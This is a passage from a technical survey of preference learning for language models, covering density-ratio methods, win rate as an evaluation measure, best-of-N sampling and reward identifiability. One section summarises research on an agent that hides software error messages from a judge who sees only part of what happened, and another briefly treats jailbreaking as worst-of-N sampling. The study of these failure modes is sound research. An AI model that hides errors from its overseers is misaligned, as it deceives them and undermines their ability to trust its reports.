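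The loss of information is small here because the preferences are fairly weak. The ratio p₊/p₋ equals w/(1 − w), so the log-ratio is the log-odds of beating a randomly drawn opponent. Averaging over opponents before taking the log-odds can shrink a reward gap but never widen it. If we multiply all the rewards by four, the true gap between C and A becomes 5.55, but the log-ratio gap is only 3.00. The log-ratio gap can't exceed ln 27, or 3.30, however strong the preferences become, because even a perfect response is sometimes compared with a copy of itself. Strong preferences are therefore harder to measure with a method that treats winners and losers separately than with one that keeps the pairs together.

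### Recovering the judge's density from the winners

Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025), in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, estimate p* from the winners' density. Their main application is recording an expert's beliefs, such as which settings of a learning algorithm will work well, by asking only which of two options seems more likely. They assume a version of Luce's rule with a known noise level s, so the log-odds of choosing one option over the other equal the difference in their log p* values divided by s.

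Suppose first that the source draws all responses equally often. In the three-response example, the winners' density is then (0.230, 0.333, 0.437), which has the right order but is flatter than (1/7, 2/7, 4/7). Raising every probability to the same power and rescaling cannot correct this, because recovering the ratio of B to A requires a power of 1.86, while recovering the ratio of C to B requires 2.56.

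Mikkola and colleagues therefore let the power vary from place to place. They work with scores, meaning gradients of log-densities, and prove that

∇ log p*(y) = τ(y) ∇ log p₊(y).

For their version of Luce's rule, the factor is

τ(y) = s × average of v / average of v(1 − v),

where v is the probability that y beats an opponent and both averages run over the opponents. They call τ a tempering field. The formula follows from differentiating the logarithm of the average win probability, since the logistic function's derivative is v(1 − v). Where y beats nearly everything, v(1 − v) is small and τ is large. The winners' density is almost flat there, so it needs the most correction.

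Mikkola and colleagues' algorithm trains a diffusion model, a generative model that learns scores, on the pairs of winners and losers. It then estimates τ, multiplies the winners' score by it, and follows the corrected score to generate samples from the estimate of p*. If the source of responses is not uniform, the algorithm first changes coordinates to make it uniform. In simulations, they report learning complex densities from hundreds to thousands of comparisons.

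The theorem gives an exact relation between two densities, so the target is recoverable in principle when τ is known. It does not bound the error for a given number of comparisons. Recovering the target also requires knowing the noise level s. If s is 2 instead of 1, the same preference probabilities in the example imply p* = (0.048, 0.190, 0.762), because log p* must be twice as spread out to produce them. The method also needs a gradient, so responses must vary continuously, as lists of numbers do, and it does not apply directly to text.

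For language models, *Beyond RLHF* (2025) describes alignment as learning a distribution. It explicitly assumes that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model for an underlying preference distribution p*, and then ties p* to the ideal language model π*. The paper calls this tie the crucial link for deriving guarantees for learning π*. Those guarantees therefore depend on the verdicts having come from the ideal model. If p* equaled π*, the target in the example would be (1/7, 2/7, 4/7). Even then, the responses would come from some other model, so the comparisons might rarely include what the ideal model would write.

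### Taking the winners as the target

A different approach makes no attempt to find a density behind the judge's choices. Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, take p₊ itself as the target. Their method, DDRO, uses separate collections of preferred and unpreferred responses and needs neither pairs nor a Bradley–Terry reward. It assumes instead that the reference model is a mixture,

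π₀ = t p₊ + (1 − t) p₋,

with the same share t of preferred responses for every prompt. This holds if the reference model writes the responses and a judge then sorts them. With one winner and one loser per comparison, t is exactly 1/2.

The mixture solves a problem that noise-contrastive estimation avoids by using known noise. A classifier could learn p₋/p₊, but here neither density is known. Dividing the mixture equation by p₊ and rearranging gives

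p₋/p₊ = (π₀/p₊ − t) / (1 − t).

DDRO replaces p₊ on the right with the model π to get g. It then adjusts π to make g match the true ratio, measuring the mismatch with a Bregman divergence, one of a family of penalties that includes squared error. Higuchi and Suzuki choose the member that gives a logistic loss, which is the average of log(1 + g) over preferred responses plus the average of log(1 + 1/g) over unpreferred ones. When g matches the true ratio exactly, π = p₊.

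Higuchi and Suzuki prove that the expected squared error between π and p₊ has two parts. One shrinks as one over the square root of the number of examples in the smaller collection, and the other depends on how far the best available model is from the target. They call this statistical consistency and contrast it with DPO, which has no such guarantee when judges depart from the Bradley–Terry model. The guarantee is for convergence to p₊, the winners' density. In the example, DDRO with unlimited judged pairs converges to (0.39, 0.33, 0.28), so the model still gives A most often. The mixture also implies that p₊ cannot exceed π₀/t. With t = 1/2, no response can more than double its probability, so C stays at or below 0.4 however strongly the judges prefer it. The DPO target at β = 1 exceeds that limit.

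In practice the loss caused gradient spikes, so Higuchi and Suzuki passed each term of the loss through a function that damps large values. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, point out that the proof no longer applies to the damped loss. They attribute the instability to the ratio p₋/p₊, which grows without limit where preferred responses are rare.

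Their alternative, RDRO, keeps the mixture assumption and the target p₊ but estimates p₊/π₀, which cannot exceed 1/t. For A, B and C, this ratio is 0.78, 1.10 and 1.40. The corresponding model ratio is π/π₀, and each example's weight in the gradient stays within fixed limits. This makes the undamped loss stable enough to use, and the consistency proof applies to that loss. RDRO also has a better error bound. At t = 1/2, ignoring a curvature constant that appears in both bounds, the leading factor is 4 for RDRO and 2/m² for DDRO, where m is the smallest probability of any response that p₊ can produce. DDRO's factor is therefore two trillion if m is one in a million.

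Both bounds are weaker for language than they look, because they limit squared differences between probabilities, and any varied model gives a whole paragraph a tiny probability. If no response has a probability above one in a million, a model that gave every preferred response a probability of zero would have a squared error of at most one in a trillion. A small squared error therefore does not guarantee a good model, although the error must still vanish in the limit.

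Takahashi and colleagues compared the methods by how often an automatic judge preferred a model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo, after correcting for length. On a dataset with only one labelled response per prompt, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 17.3% with RDRO, 15.7% with DDRO and 9.3% with KTO, an earlier method for unpaired labels. On a second dataset, which had both a preferred and an unpreferred response for each prompt, it scored 17.1% with RDRO, 17.3% with DDRO and 16.0% with DPO, the only one of the three that could use the pairs. Discarding the pairing therefore did no visible harm to the Llama model, but it apparently hurt the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, which scored 12.4% with DPO and 8.8% with RDRO.

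These scores do not test the mixture assumption. The one-response dataset derives from UltraFeedback, a 2023 collection that predates Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, so those models cannot have written the responses. Takahashi and colleagues also concede that the share of preferred responses may vary between prompts. RDRO seems to work reasonably well when its assumption is only roughly true, but its proof does not cover that case.

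They mention another density-ratio method, which they say has no guarantee of statistical consistency. Kim, Bae and colleagues proposed it in 2025 in *Preference optimization by estimating the ratio of the data distribution*, and it requires paired comparisons, as DPO does.

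## Win rate as the measure of a model

Ranking accuracy, contextual preference accuracy and closeness to a target density can order the same two models differently. Zhang and Ranganath argue that preference data justify only evaluations that are forms of win rate. A model's win rate against an opponent is the probability that the judge prefers the model's response when both answer the same randomly drawn prompt.

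For a single prompt with the reference model as the opponent, the win rate of a model π is the sum of π(y)w(y) over the responses y. Here w(y) is again the average preference for y, the probability that y beats a random draw from the reference model. It is 0.39 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.70 for C. The reference model scores exactly 0.5 against itself, and no model can score above 0.70.

### The premises and the proof

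Zhang and Ranganath consider any rule that scores a model against an opponent on a distribution of prompts. They place two requirements on the rule, which we can call the preference premise and the linearity premise.

The preference premise applies when there is only one prompt x, the model always answers y, and the opponent always answers y'. In this case, a higher preference probability η(x, y, y') must give a higher score, and equal probabilities must give equal scores, even for different prompts.

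The linearity premise requires the score on a mixture to be the weighted average of the scores on its parts. If 30% of prompts are about cooking and 70% are about law, the score must be 0.3 times the score on cooking plus 0.7 times the score on law. The same rule applies to a mixture of opponents, and to a model that behaves like one model 30% of the time and like another 70% of the time. Each response therefore counts in proportion to how often it occurs.

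The only rules that satisfy both premises have the form

score = E[h(η(x, y, y'))],

where E averages over prompts, the model's responses and the opponent's responses, and h is a fixed increasing function. With finitely many prompts and responses, the proof is as follows.

1. Any distribution is a mixture of certainties. The reference model in the example is 50% "always A", 30% "always B" and 20% "always C".
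2. Apply linearity to the prompts, the model and the opponent in turn. The score becomes a sum over all combinations of x, y and y'. Each combination's own score has a weight equal to the probability of that combination.
3. By the preference premise, the score of a single combination depends only on η and increases with it. Call it h(η).
4. The weighted sum is then the average of h(η). Conversely, any such average satisfies both premises.

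The proof is short because the premises already contain most of the conclusion, so the theorem is only as convincing as they are. The premises rightly exclude some measures, such as ranking accuracy, which violates linearity because it counts a pair of responses in full even if the model almost never produces either of them. The earlier model that produces gibberish 90% of the time has perfect ranking accuracy, but if gibberish loses to A, B and C with probability 0.999, the model's win rate is only about 0.06.

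### Choosing the transformation and the opponent

The theorem does not fix h or the opponent. Setting h(η) = η gives the ordinary win rate. Setting h to the log-odds gives the model's expected reward minus the opponent's, if the Bradley–Terry model holds. Up to a constant, the expected reward that RLHF maximises is therefore also a win rate in Zhang and Ranganath's broad sense.

These choices can change which model is better. The table compares a model that always answers B with one that answers A half the time and C half the time.

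| Evaluation | Always B | Half A, half C |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the reference model | 0.550 | 0.545 |
| Win rate against a model that always answers A | 0.667 | 0.650 |
| Win rate against a model that always answers C | 0.333 | 0.350 |
| Average log-odds against the reference model | 0.208 | 0.208 |
| Average odds against the reference model | 1.40 | 1.75 |

Every row satisfies both premises and uses the same preferences. "Always B" has the better win rate against the reference model but the worse one against "always C". With log-odds, the two models tie against every opponent, because the opponent's expected reward is the same constant in both scores. This independence requires an exact Bradley–Terry reward. Log-odds are also unbounded, so a few nearly certain verdicts can dominate the average.

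Zhang and Ranganath can reasonably reply that the choice of opponent should depend on the decision at hand. For example, a developer considering replacing a deployed model wants to know how often the new one would beat it. The function h is harder to choose this way, because it sets how much a strong preference counts compared with a weak one, and the verdicts don't determine that.

Later theoretical work has also moved from expected reward to win rate. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) calls expected reward "a somewhat artificial construct", since nobody observes the reward directly. The paper studies best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from a model and uses a fitted reward to select one. Its win rate counts 1 when the response's true reward is higher than the opponent's, 1/2 for a tie and 0 otherwise. This is a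 limiting case of the theorem, in which h jumps from 0 to 1 at η = 1/2. On this measure, "always B" scores 0.650 against the reference model and the mixture of A and C scores 0.575, a much wider gap than in the table.

Huang and colleagues had earlier found best-of-N suboptimal for expected reward and recommended a more complicated method. Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-N is optimal for win rate if N is well chosen and the fitted reward orders most pairs of typical responses correctly. They also prove that the more complicated method can be arbitrarily worse for win rate than their modified version of best-of-N. The conclusions differ partly because the two analyses evaluate methods differently and partly because they measure errors in the fitted reward differently. Low error in Sriraman and Block's sense does not guarantee a high expected reward, so a developer can't assume that a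 method with a guarantee for either win rate or expected reward will do well on the other.

Sriraman and Block first use the reference model as the opponent. They then extend their results to opponents close enough to the reference model, since public evaluations such as AlpacaEval often use a strong outside model like GPT-4 as the opponent.

### Objections to the premises

A model's score against a fixed opponent is an average over its responses, so no model can score higher than one that always gives the best response, whatever h is. If two poems are equally good, no evaluation that satisfies the premises can score a model that alternates between them higher than a model that always writes the same one. In the example, the best model always answers C. The KL penalty is meant to prevent this distribution collapse, but it is not linear in the model, so the KL-regularised objective is not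 a win rate.

Zhang and Ranganath can reply that the data compare single responses, so they contain no information about the value of variety. A developer who wants variety has to add that aim separately, through a penalty or by asking judges to compare sets of responses. This seems right, but it narrows the theorem to the claim that win rate is the only evaluation based solely on the preferences and the frequencies. A developer may have good reasons to use other information as well.

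Linearity also makes a rare bad output count only in proportion to its frequency. Let D again be the gibberish response. A model that answers C 99% of the time and D 1% of the time has a win rate of 0.693 against the reference model, the same as a model that answers C 95.3% of the time and B otherwise. A different h, such as the log-odds, can separate them; the model without gibberish then averages about 0.87 and the other about 0.82. But no h can express a rule such as "judge each model by its worst 1% of responses", because that rule is not linear in the model.

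Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) make this objection to methods that optimise average preference in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*. They replace the average with a convex risk measure, a tool from mathematical finance that can give extra weight to bad outcomes. They report consistent gains in safety and no statistically significant loss of win rate.

In the version they analyse most fully, however, the risk measure applies to the opponent's responses. A response gets less credit if it does badly against some of them, but the model's score is still an ordinary average over its own responses. The score is therefore still linear in the model, though not in the opponent, and would penalise the 1% of gibberish only in proportion. Horwitz and colleagues also allow risk measures over prompts, sampled responses and groups of annotators.

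Training for ordinary win rate is also mismatched with deployment if the system selects among several responses instead of returning a single random draw, as *InfAlign* (2024) shows. Of the two models in the table, "always B" has the higher win rate against the reference model with single draws, at 0.550 compared with 0.545 for the mixture of A and C. If the system draws twice and keeps the response with the higher reward, the mixture produces C three times in four and its win rate rises to 0.623, while "always B" stays at 0.550.

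The same work treats jailbreaking as the reverse case, in which an attacker samples N responses and the worst one counts. If each draw has a 1% chance of producing D, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting it at least once. *InfAlign* shows that developers can account for such procedures by transforming the reward before ordinary RLHF training, and reports improvements of 3–8% in the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence.

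The premises still hold despite this objection if we apply them to the complete system, including the selection step. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) does this by estimating the probability that a best-of-N response beats a response from a chosen opponent, such as an ordinary draw from the same reference model. The paper notes that defining and estimating this probability does not require the Bradley–Terry model.

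The preference premise has its own weakness when users disagree. Suppose 60% of users get 2 more units of reward from y than from y', the other 40% get 6 units less, and each user's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model based on that user's rewards. The pooled probability that y wins is 0.53, so any h applied to the pooled η favours y, even though its average reward is 1.2 units lower than that of y'.

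*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility a method can lose in this way by the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average and the learned model's average. This ratio grows with how sharply users' choices respond to utility. Even without a KL constraint, the ratio for RLHF and DPO is at least about twice that of the best possible method, and in the general setting it can be exponentially large or unbounded. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model by playing it against an opponent on pairwise preferences, has the best guarantee.

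The theorem can handle diverse users if the dataset records who made each comparison. We can then treat the user as part of the prompt, and η becomes that user's preference probability. If h is the log-odds, the score of y against y' is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 6 = −1.2, which is the correct change in average reward. If h gives the ordinary win rate instead, y still wins 53% of the time.

### What a training objective should guarantee

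Zhang and Ranganath use win rate to judge training objectives as well as finished models. An objective has win rate-correspondence if improving it always improves some form of win rate. It has win rate-consistency if the model that optimises the objective also maximises that form of win rate. If the objective includes a KL penalty, both properties refer to win rate minus the penalty.

RLHF has both consistency and correspondence if the fitted reward is accurate and the Bradley–Terry model holds. Its objective then equals the average log-odds minus the KL penalty, plus a constant, so raising the objective always raises the penalized log-odds. DPO has the same optimum if the Bradley–Terry reward is exact, the comparisons cover every response, and the model can represent the solution. DPO is then consistent, but Zhang and Ranganath show with counterexamples that it lacks correspondence.

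For example, suppose the gibberish response D now appears in one comparison in a thousand and nearly always loses, while the remaining comparisons divide equally among the pairs from A, B and C. Training starts at the reference model and moves to the same model as before, which answers with D 90% of the time. Its predictions for A, B and C are perfect, and the comparisons that involve D are too rare to affect the loss much. The DPO loss falls from 0.693 to about 0.60, while the win rate falls from 0.5 to about 0.06. Further training would eventually correct this, because the exact minimum gives D very little probability, but a developer who stopped here would have a much worse model with a lower loss. Wills and colleagues likewise do not claim that high contextual preference accuracy establishes that a model's responses are better.

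Comparing DPO losses across different values of β is also misleading. The loss depends on β multiplied by a difference in log-ratios, so halving β and doubling the difference leaves it unchanged. In the example, the β = 1 and β = 0.5 targets both have a loss of 0.591, each measured at its own β, but their win rates are 0.571 and 0.632. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) found this problem in real training, where two runs with matching losses differed by about 14 percentage points in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. It concludes that neither training nor validation loss can be used to select β. A developer needs to sample responses and have them judged instead.

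### Fine-tuning on preferred responses

A simpler method discards the losing responses and trains the model to imitate the winners. If both responses come from the reference model, unlimited data and a flexible enough model lead to the winners' density, 2π₀(y)w(y). Zhang and Ranganath prove that this model's win rate against the reference model is

0.5 + 2 Var(w),

where Var(w) is the variance of average preference over responses from the reference model. To see why, multiply the winners' density by w and sum, which gives 2E[w²]. The average of w is 1/2, because a model beats itself half the time, so E[w²] equals Var(w) + 1/4. With many prompts, Var(w) is the average of the variances for the individual prompts.

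In the example, the variance is 0.5 × 0.11² + 0.3 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.20² = 0.0148. The formula gives 0.5296, which agrees with the direct calculation, 0.39 × 0.39 + 0.33 × 0.55 + 0.28 × 0.70.

| Model | Win rate against the reference model |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 |
| Fine-tuned on winners | 0.530 |
| KL-regularised target, β = 1 | 0.571 |
| KL-regularised target, β = 0.5 | 0.632 |
| Always C | 0.700 |

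Fine-tuning on winners is not consistent, because it falls well short of the maximum win rate even with unlimited data. It improves the win rate most when the reference model's responses vary widely in quality, and not at all when they are all equally good. The win rate with this method can reach at most 2/3. It does so when the judge always picks the better response and ties never occur, because average preferences are then as spread out as possible. They are uniform between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. Best-of-two sampling with a perfect selector has the same win rate, because each winner in the training data is the better of two draws.

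A developer can raise the win rate further by sampling new pairs from the fine-tuned model, collecting new verdicts and fine-tuning on the new winners. In the example, a second round raises the win rate against the original reference model to 0.561, still below that of the β = 1 target. Lowering β raises the KL-regularised target's win rate without new data. The derivative of this win rate with respect to 1/β is the covariance between reward and average preference w. The covariance is never negative under the Bradley–Terry model, since a response with a higher reward has a higher w.

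Fine-tuning on winners lacks correspondence too. Its loss is the average of −log π(y) over the winning responses. This loss is 1.474 for the β = 0.5 target and 1.118 for the unchanged reference model. Going from the target back to the reference model would therefore lower the loss, even though the win rate would fall from 0.632 to 0.5.

### Training loss and win rate in experiments

A good optimum helps only if training gets near it. Zhang and Ranganath tested this with Pythia-2.8B on the OpenAssistant conversations and Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness (HH). They treated an oracle judge's preferences as the truth, so they could study the objectives separately from disagreement among human judges. They varied h and β, which determine the best possible model under each objective.

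How far a run had reduced its training loss strongly predicted its win rate (p = 8.27 × 10⁻⁵), but the choices of h and β were not significant predictors. The link between loss and win rate is partly expected, because an objective that directly optimises win rate includes it in the loss. The lack of a clear effect from β is more informative, because in theory a smaller β should give a higher win rate, as it does in the example. The runs probably ended too far from their optima for the difference to show. Zhang and Ranganath blame difficulties in optimisation, and convergence theory gives one reason why policy-gradient training can stall.

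But the evidence that h and β matter little is weak. The evaluation used 100 test prompts. If each prompt gives one win or loss, a win rate near one half has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between the β = 1 and β = 0.5 targets in the example. The oracle judge was only 68.8% accurate, so a high win rate under its preferences need not mean that people would like the responses as much. Pythia-2.8B is also very small by current standards. A larger model or a better training algorithm might get close enough to its optimum for h and β to make a measurable difference.

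## What comparisons reveal about a reward

A win rate depends only on the preference probabilities, but the KL-regularised objective needs a reward, and its solution depends on the sizes of the reward gaps. Suppose that some reward generates the verdicts, and that a developer has unlimited comparisons and so knows η exactly for every pair the judges see. The reward is identifiable if no other reward fits these probabilities. A reward for single responses is never identifiable in this sense, so the useful questions are how the rewards that fit can differ and whether those differences affect what the developer wants to do.

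### What the Bradley–Terry model determines

Let r and r̃ be two rewards that give the same preference probabilities under the Bradley–Terry model. The log-odds of each pair equal the reward gap, so the gaps must agree:

r̃(x, y) − r̃(x, y') = r(x, y) − r(x, y').

Rearranging gives r̃(x, y) − r(x, y) = r̃(x, y') − r(x, y'), so the two rewards differ by the same amount, c(x), for every response to x. If judges compare every pair, the comparisons therefore determine the reward up to one constant per prompt, which does not affect the logistic loss.

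This constant has no effect on the optimal model. Adding c(x) to the reward multiplies every product π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) and their sum Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), so the factor cancels when we divide by Z(x). In the three-response example, the rewards (0, ln 2, ln 4) and (10, 10 + ln 2, 10 + ln 4) give the same target at β = 1.

The "reward" in this proof is whatever drives the verdicts, which may not be quality. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers judges who attend to only part of the difference between two responses and otherwise follow defaults, such as a preference for concise answers or familiar formats. A Bradley–Terry reward can represent such a default perfectly. B's lead of 0.693 over A could come entirely from quality. It could also be the sum of a quality gap of −0.307 and a bonus of 1 for B's format, which would make A the better response, and comparisons alone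 can't distinguish the two explanations.

### Judges with no noise, or an unknown amount

Now suppose the judge always picks the response with the higher reward. C always beats B, and B always beats A, so any rewards that increase from A to B to C fit the comparisons. The rewards (0, 1, 1.5) and (0, 1, 3) both make C the best response, but they rank models differently. A model that always answers B has an expected reward of 1 under both, while a model that answers A half the time and C half the time has 0.75 under the first and 1.5 under the second. The KL-regularised target at β = 1 also differs, giving C a probability of 0.41 under the first and 0.75 under the second.

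A judge who makes mistakes is therefore more informative than a perfect one, provided the developer knows how mistakes become rarer as the gap in reward between two outputs grows. The developer can then infer the size of the gap from how often the judge is wrong.

If the developer does not know how noisy the judge is, comparisons cannot determine the scale of the reward, as was the case when estimating a judge's density, because doubling both the noise and the rewards gives the same verdicts. At β = 1, the target's probability for C is either 0.421 or 0.653, depending on the noise level the developer assumes. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, points out that the developer can avoid this problem by limiting the divergence instead of setting β. The original β = 1 target has a KL divergence of 0.161 from the reference model. With that limit, doubling the rewards raises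 the matching β from 1 to 2, and the model stays the same.

The noise may also vary between responses. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response a normally distributed utility with its own mean and standard deviation. Preferences don't change if we shift all the means together, or multiply all the means and standard deviations by the same number. The paper proposes collecting, for each response, the probability that its utility exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. Each probability shows how many standard deviations separate the mean from one threshold. The distance between the thresholds is known, so the two probabilities determine the standard deviation and the mean.

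Noise can differ between judges too. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), the judges have unknown reliabilities, and some may systematically answer in reverse. Negating the reward and swapping the reliable judges with the reversed ones then fits the comparisons equally well. Which version training finds depends on how the reward is initialised. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies a related ambiguity, in which an even split may come from lasting differences between judges or from ties that a forced choice hides.

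### An unknown link function

The link function turns a reward gap into a probability. It is logistic in the Bradley–Terry model and the cumulative normal curve in the Thurstone–Mosteller model. Under the normal curve, the example's win probability of 2/3 corresponds to a gap of 0.431, so the steps from A to B and from B to C add up to 0.861, but the direct comparison of C with A, at 4/5, gives 0.842. The normal curve therefore cannot be exactly right for these preferences, though the developer would need about 55,000 verdicts on each pair for the discrepancy to reach twice its standard error.

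The choice of link matters more when preferences are nearly certain. For a preference of 99.9%, the logistic link implies a gap ten times the one between A and B, while the normal link implies a gap about seven times the one between A and B.

Even if we know only that the link is strictly increasing, win probabilities determine much more than the order of the rewards, which is all we can learn from a noiseless judge. In the example, B beats A as often as C beats B, so the two reward gaps are equal. Since they add up to the gap between A and C, B lies exactly halfway between A and C.

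Kallus's theorem extends this reasoning. Suppose two rewards, each with its own link, both fit the preferences. A gap of u under the first reward then corresponds to a gap of m(u) under the second, where m is an increasing function. Gaps add under both rewards, so

m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v).

If u and v take enough different values, the only increasing functions with this property have the form m(u) = au. Comparisons therefore leave only the reward's overall scale and a constant for each prompt undetermined. The theorem requires at least three responses, a rich range of reward gaps, and the same link function for all prompts and pairs. The last condition is probably the most doubtful, since judges may find some prompts much harder than others.

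Kallus uses the result to train a model without choosing a link in advance, and proves that the method converges to the best model within the divergence limit. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) uses the verdicts only to estimate the sign of the difference in value between alternatives, which is enough to improve a policy and requires no link.

### Responses that no comparison joins

Suppose the prompt has two more possible responses, E and F, both in French. English-speaking judges compare A, B and C with one another, and French-speaking judges compare E with F and prefer F two times in three. Nobody compares an English response with a French one. E and F can then have rewards k and k + ln 2 for any number k, so each group has its own free constant.

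This constant affects the target model. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C the probabilities 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, and gives E and F 0.25 each. At β = 1, the target model answers in French 44% of the time if k = 0, 94% if k = 3, and 4% if k = −3, even though each of these three models is optimal for a reward that fits every verdict.

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) defines identifiability relative to the comparison graph, in which a line joins any two items that judges compare. If the graph is connected, one constraint, such as requiring the rewards to sum to zero, is enough to determine every reward. A single English–French pair would be enough to connect the groups if verdicts were unlimited, but when data are limited, the pattern of connections also affects how quickly the estimates improve.

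The free constant for each prompt arises in the same way, because judges don't compare answers to different prompts. This constant is harmless because a model can't move probability from one prompt to another, whereas it can easily move probability from English answers to French ones.

A neural network will return rewards for both languages even if the data contain no comparisons between them, so a developer may not notice the gap. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows the problem in a linear model, where the reward is a weighted sum of features of the response. Only weights that affect the difference between compared responses are identifiable. If every comparison is within one language, the feature "is in French" always cancels, and its weight depends on how it was initialized and on any penalty on the weights. *ResponseRank* (2025) raises the same concern about datasets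 that compare responses only within domains.

### Sequences of actions

An agent that operates a computer or holds a long conversation takes many actions, and a judge may compare two recorded stretches of its behaviour. In the theory, each step has a reward that can depend on the state before it, the action and the state after it. The return of a stretch is the sum of its rewards, with later ones multiplied by powers of a discount factor γ. The judge's choices are usually assumed to follow a Bradley–Terry model with returns in place of rewards, so the developer has to infer the reward for each step from comparisons of sums.

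*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which changes to the reward leave each kind of data unchanged.

| What the judge compares | What remains free in the reward |
|---|---|
| Any possible stretches, with logistic noise | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Whole episodes, with logistic noise | Rewards for unreachable steps, and potential shaping |
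| Any possible stretches, with no noise | Rewards for impossible steps and the scale, and in some environments other order-preserving changes |
| Gambles over whole episodes, with no noise | Rewards for unreachable steps, potential shaping and the scale |

The first result is so strong because it allows us to compare a single step with an empty stretch, whose return is zero. The log-odds of that comparison then give the step's reward directly.

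Potential shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s'. Over an episode, the additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + …

Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). If all starting states have the same Φ, every return shifts by the same amount, and no comparison changes. The optimal behaviour doesn't change either.

In the last row, the judge chooses between gambles, which recovers most of the information about the reward that is lost when verdicts are noiseless. If the judge is indifferent between B and a coin toss that yields A or C, then B's reward is halfway between the rewards of A and C.

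In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) require only that the comparisons determine which behaviour is optimal. They give three situations in which comparisons based on summed reward fail to do even this.

- The judge makes no mistakes. A safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an equal chance of earning a prize or losing 10. The judge prefers winning to safety and safety to losing, whether the prize is 11 or 9. The risky action is worth 0.5 on average with the larger prize and −0.5 with the smaller one.
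- Episodes can end at different times, but the judge compares only stretches of equal length. Adding 2 to the reward for every step then changes no verdict. In a maze with a reward of −1 per step, the best plan is to reach the exit quickly. After the addition each step earns 1, and the best plan is never to leave.
- The judge compares single steps, and the discount factor is unknown. If the choice is between 1 now and 1.5 at the next step, waiting is better at γ = 0.9 but worse at γ = 0.5. Single-step comparisons do not depend on γ at all.

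The maze is consistent with the first row of Skalse and colleagues' table, because a comparison with an empty stretch would reveal the added 2.

Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge a stretch by its regret, which is the expected return lost by not taking the best available actions. Optimal stretches have zero regret and all others have more, so the top of the ranking identifies the optimal actions even without noise. In the gamble with a prize of 11, a judge who follows this rule prefers the risky action even when it loses. The result requires judges who can recognise optimal actions, which seems least likely on the hard tasks where developers most need help. In a simple delivery game, regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did.

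Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that the distinction matters less for ordinary chat models, because the two rules differ little for a single response. It matters more for training agents that act over many steps.

### When the judge sees only part of what happened

Agents also do work that the judge never sees. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the judge sees some observations, forms a belief about what happened, and compares expected returns under that belief. Even if the developer knows these beliefs exactly, the verdicts determine the return only up to a constant and a further set of changes. These are the changes in return that a reward for individual states could produce and that average to zero under the judge's belief after every possible observation.

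In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can hide error messages. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden any errors. Suppose the judge considers the two cases equally likely and the verdicts imply an average return of 4. The developer can't tell whether both cases have a return of 4, or one has 8 and the other 0, or which one has the 8. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which behaviour is optimal.

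Lang and colleagues tested two such examples with simulated judges, using two settings of each. Ordinary RLHF failed in all four cases. A version given the judge's beliefs succeeded in both settings of the unambiguous example. In the ambiguous example, it succeeded in one setting and failed in the other, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success to luck.

### Which uses tolerate the ambiguity

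Skalse and colleagues give a general test for whether data are sufficient for a purpose. The data are sufficient if every reward that fits them leads to the same result. The table below shows the results of this test for single responses. The last column covers ranking responses by the sum of the fitted reward and a second one, such as a safety reward from other judges.

| Change to the reward | Best response | Target at a fixed β | Target at a fixed KL limit | Ranking by the sum |
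|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant for each prompt | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiply all rewards by one number | Same | Can change | Same | Can change |
| Stretch the gaps but keep the order | Same | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Shift one unconnected group | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change |

Adding rewards is risky because each one is measured in units of its own judges' noise. Suppose the safety rewards of A, B and C are 1, 0.5 and 0. Adding them to the original rewards gives totals of 1, 1.19 and 1.39, so C is best. If the safety judges are twice as noisy as assumed, their rewards should be 2, 1 and 0, and the totals become 2, 1.69 and 1.39, so A is best.

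The constant for each prompt is harmless in every case in the table, but it matters if the developer compares rewards across prompts. For example, it determines whether a rule such as "refuse to answer if the best reward is below zero" leads to a refusal.

Because a model has limited capacity, training it on multiple prompts may improve one answer at the expense of another. In a DPO run that Whitfill and Slocum (2025) followed in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, 27% of the validation prompts had a higher loss than at the start. They prove that no method using only rankings of responses can always choose the best available model, because the rankings don't show whether correcting a medical error is worth more than improving the style of two other answers.

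Under the Bradley–Terry model, choice frequencies do measure the size of each improvement. Whitfill and Slocum reply that frequency is a poor measure of importance, since people would choose a correctly spelled answer over a misspelled one almost as reliably as safe medical advice over dangerous advice. This objection is strong, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not resolve it.

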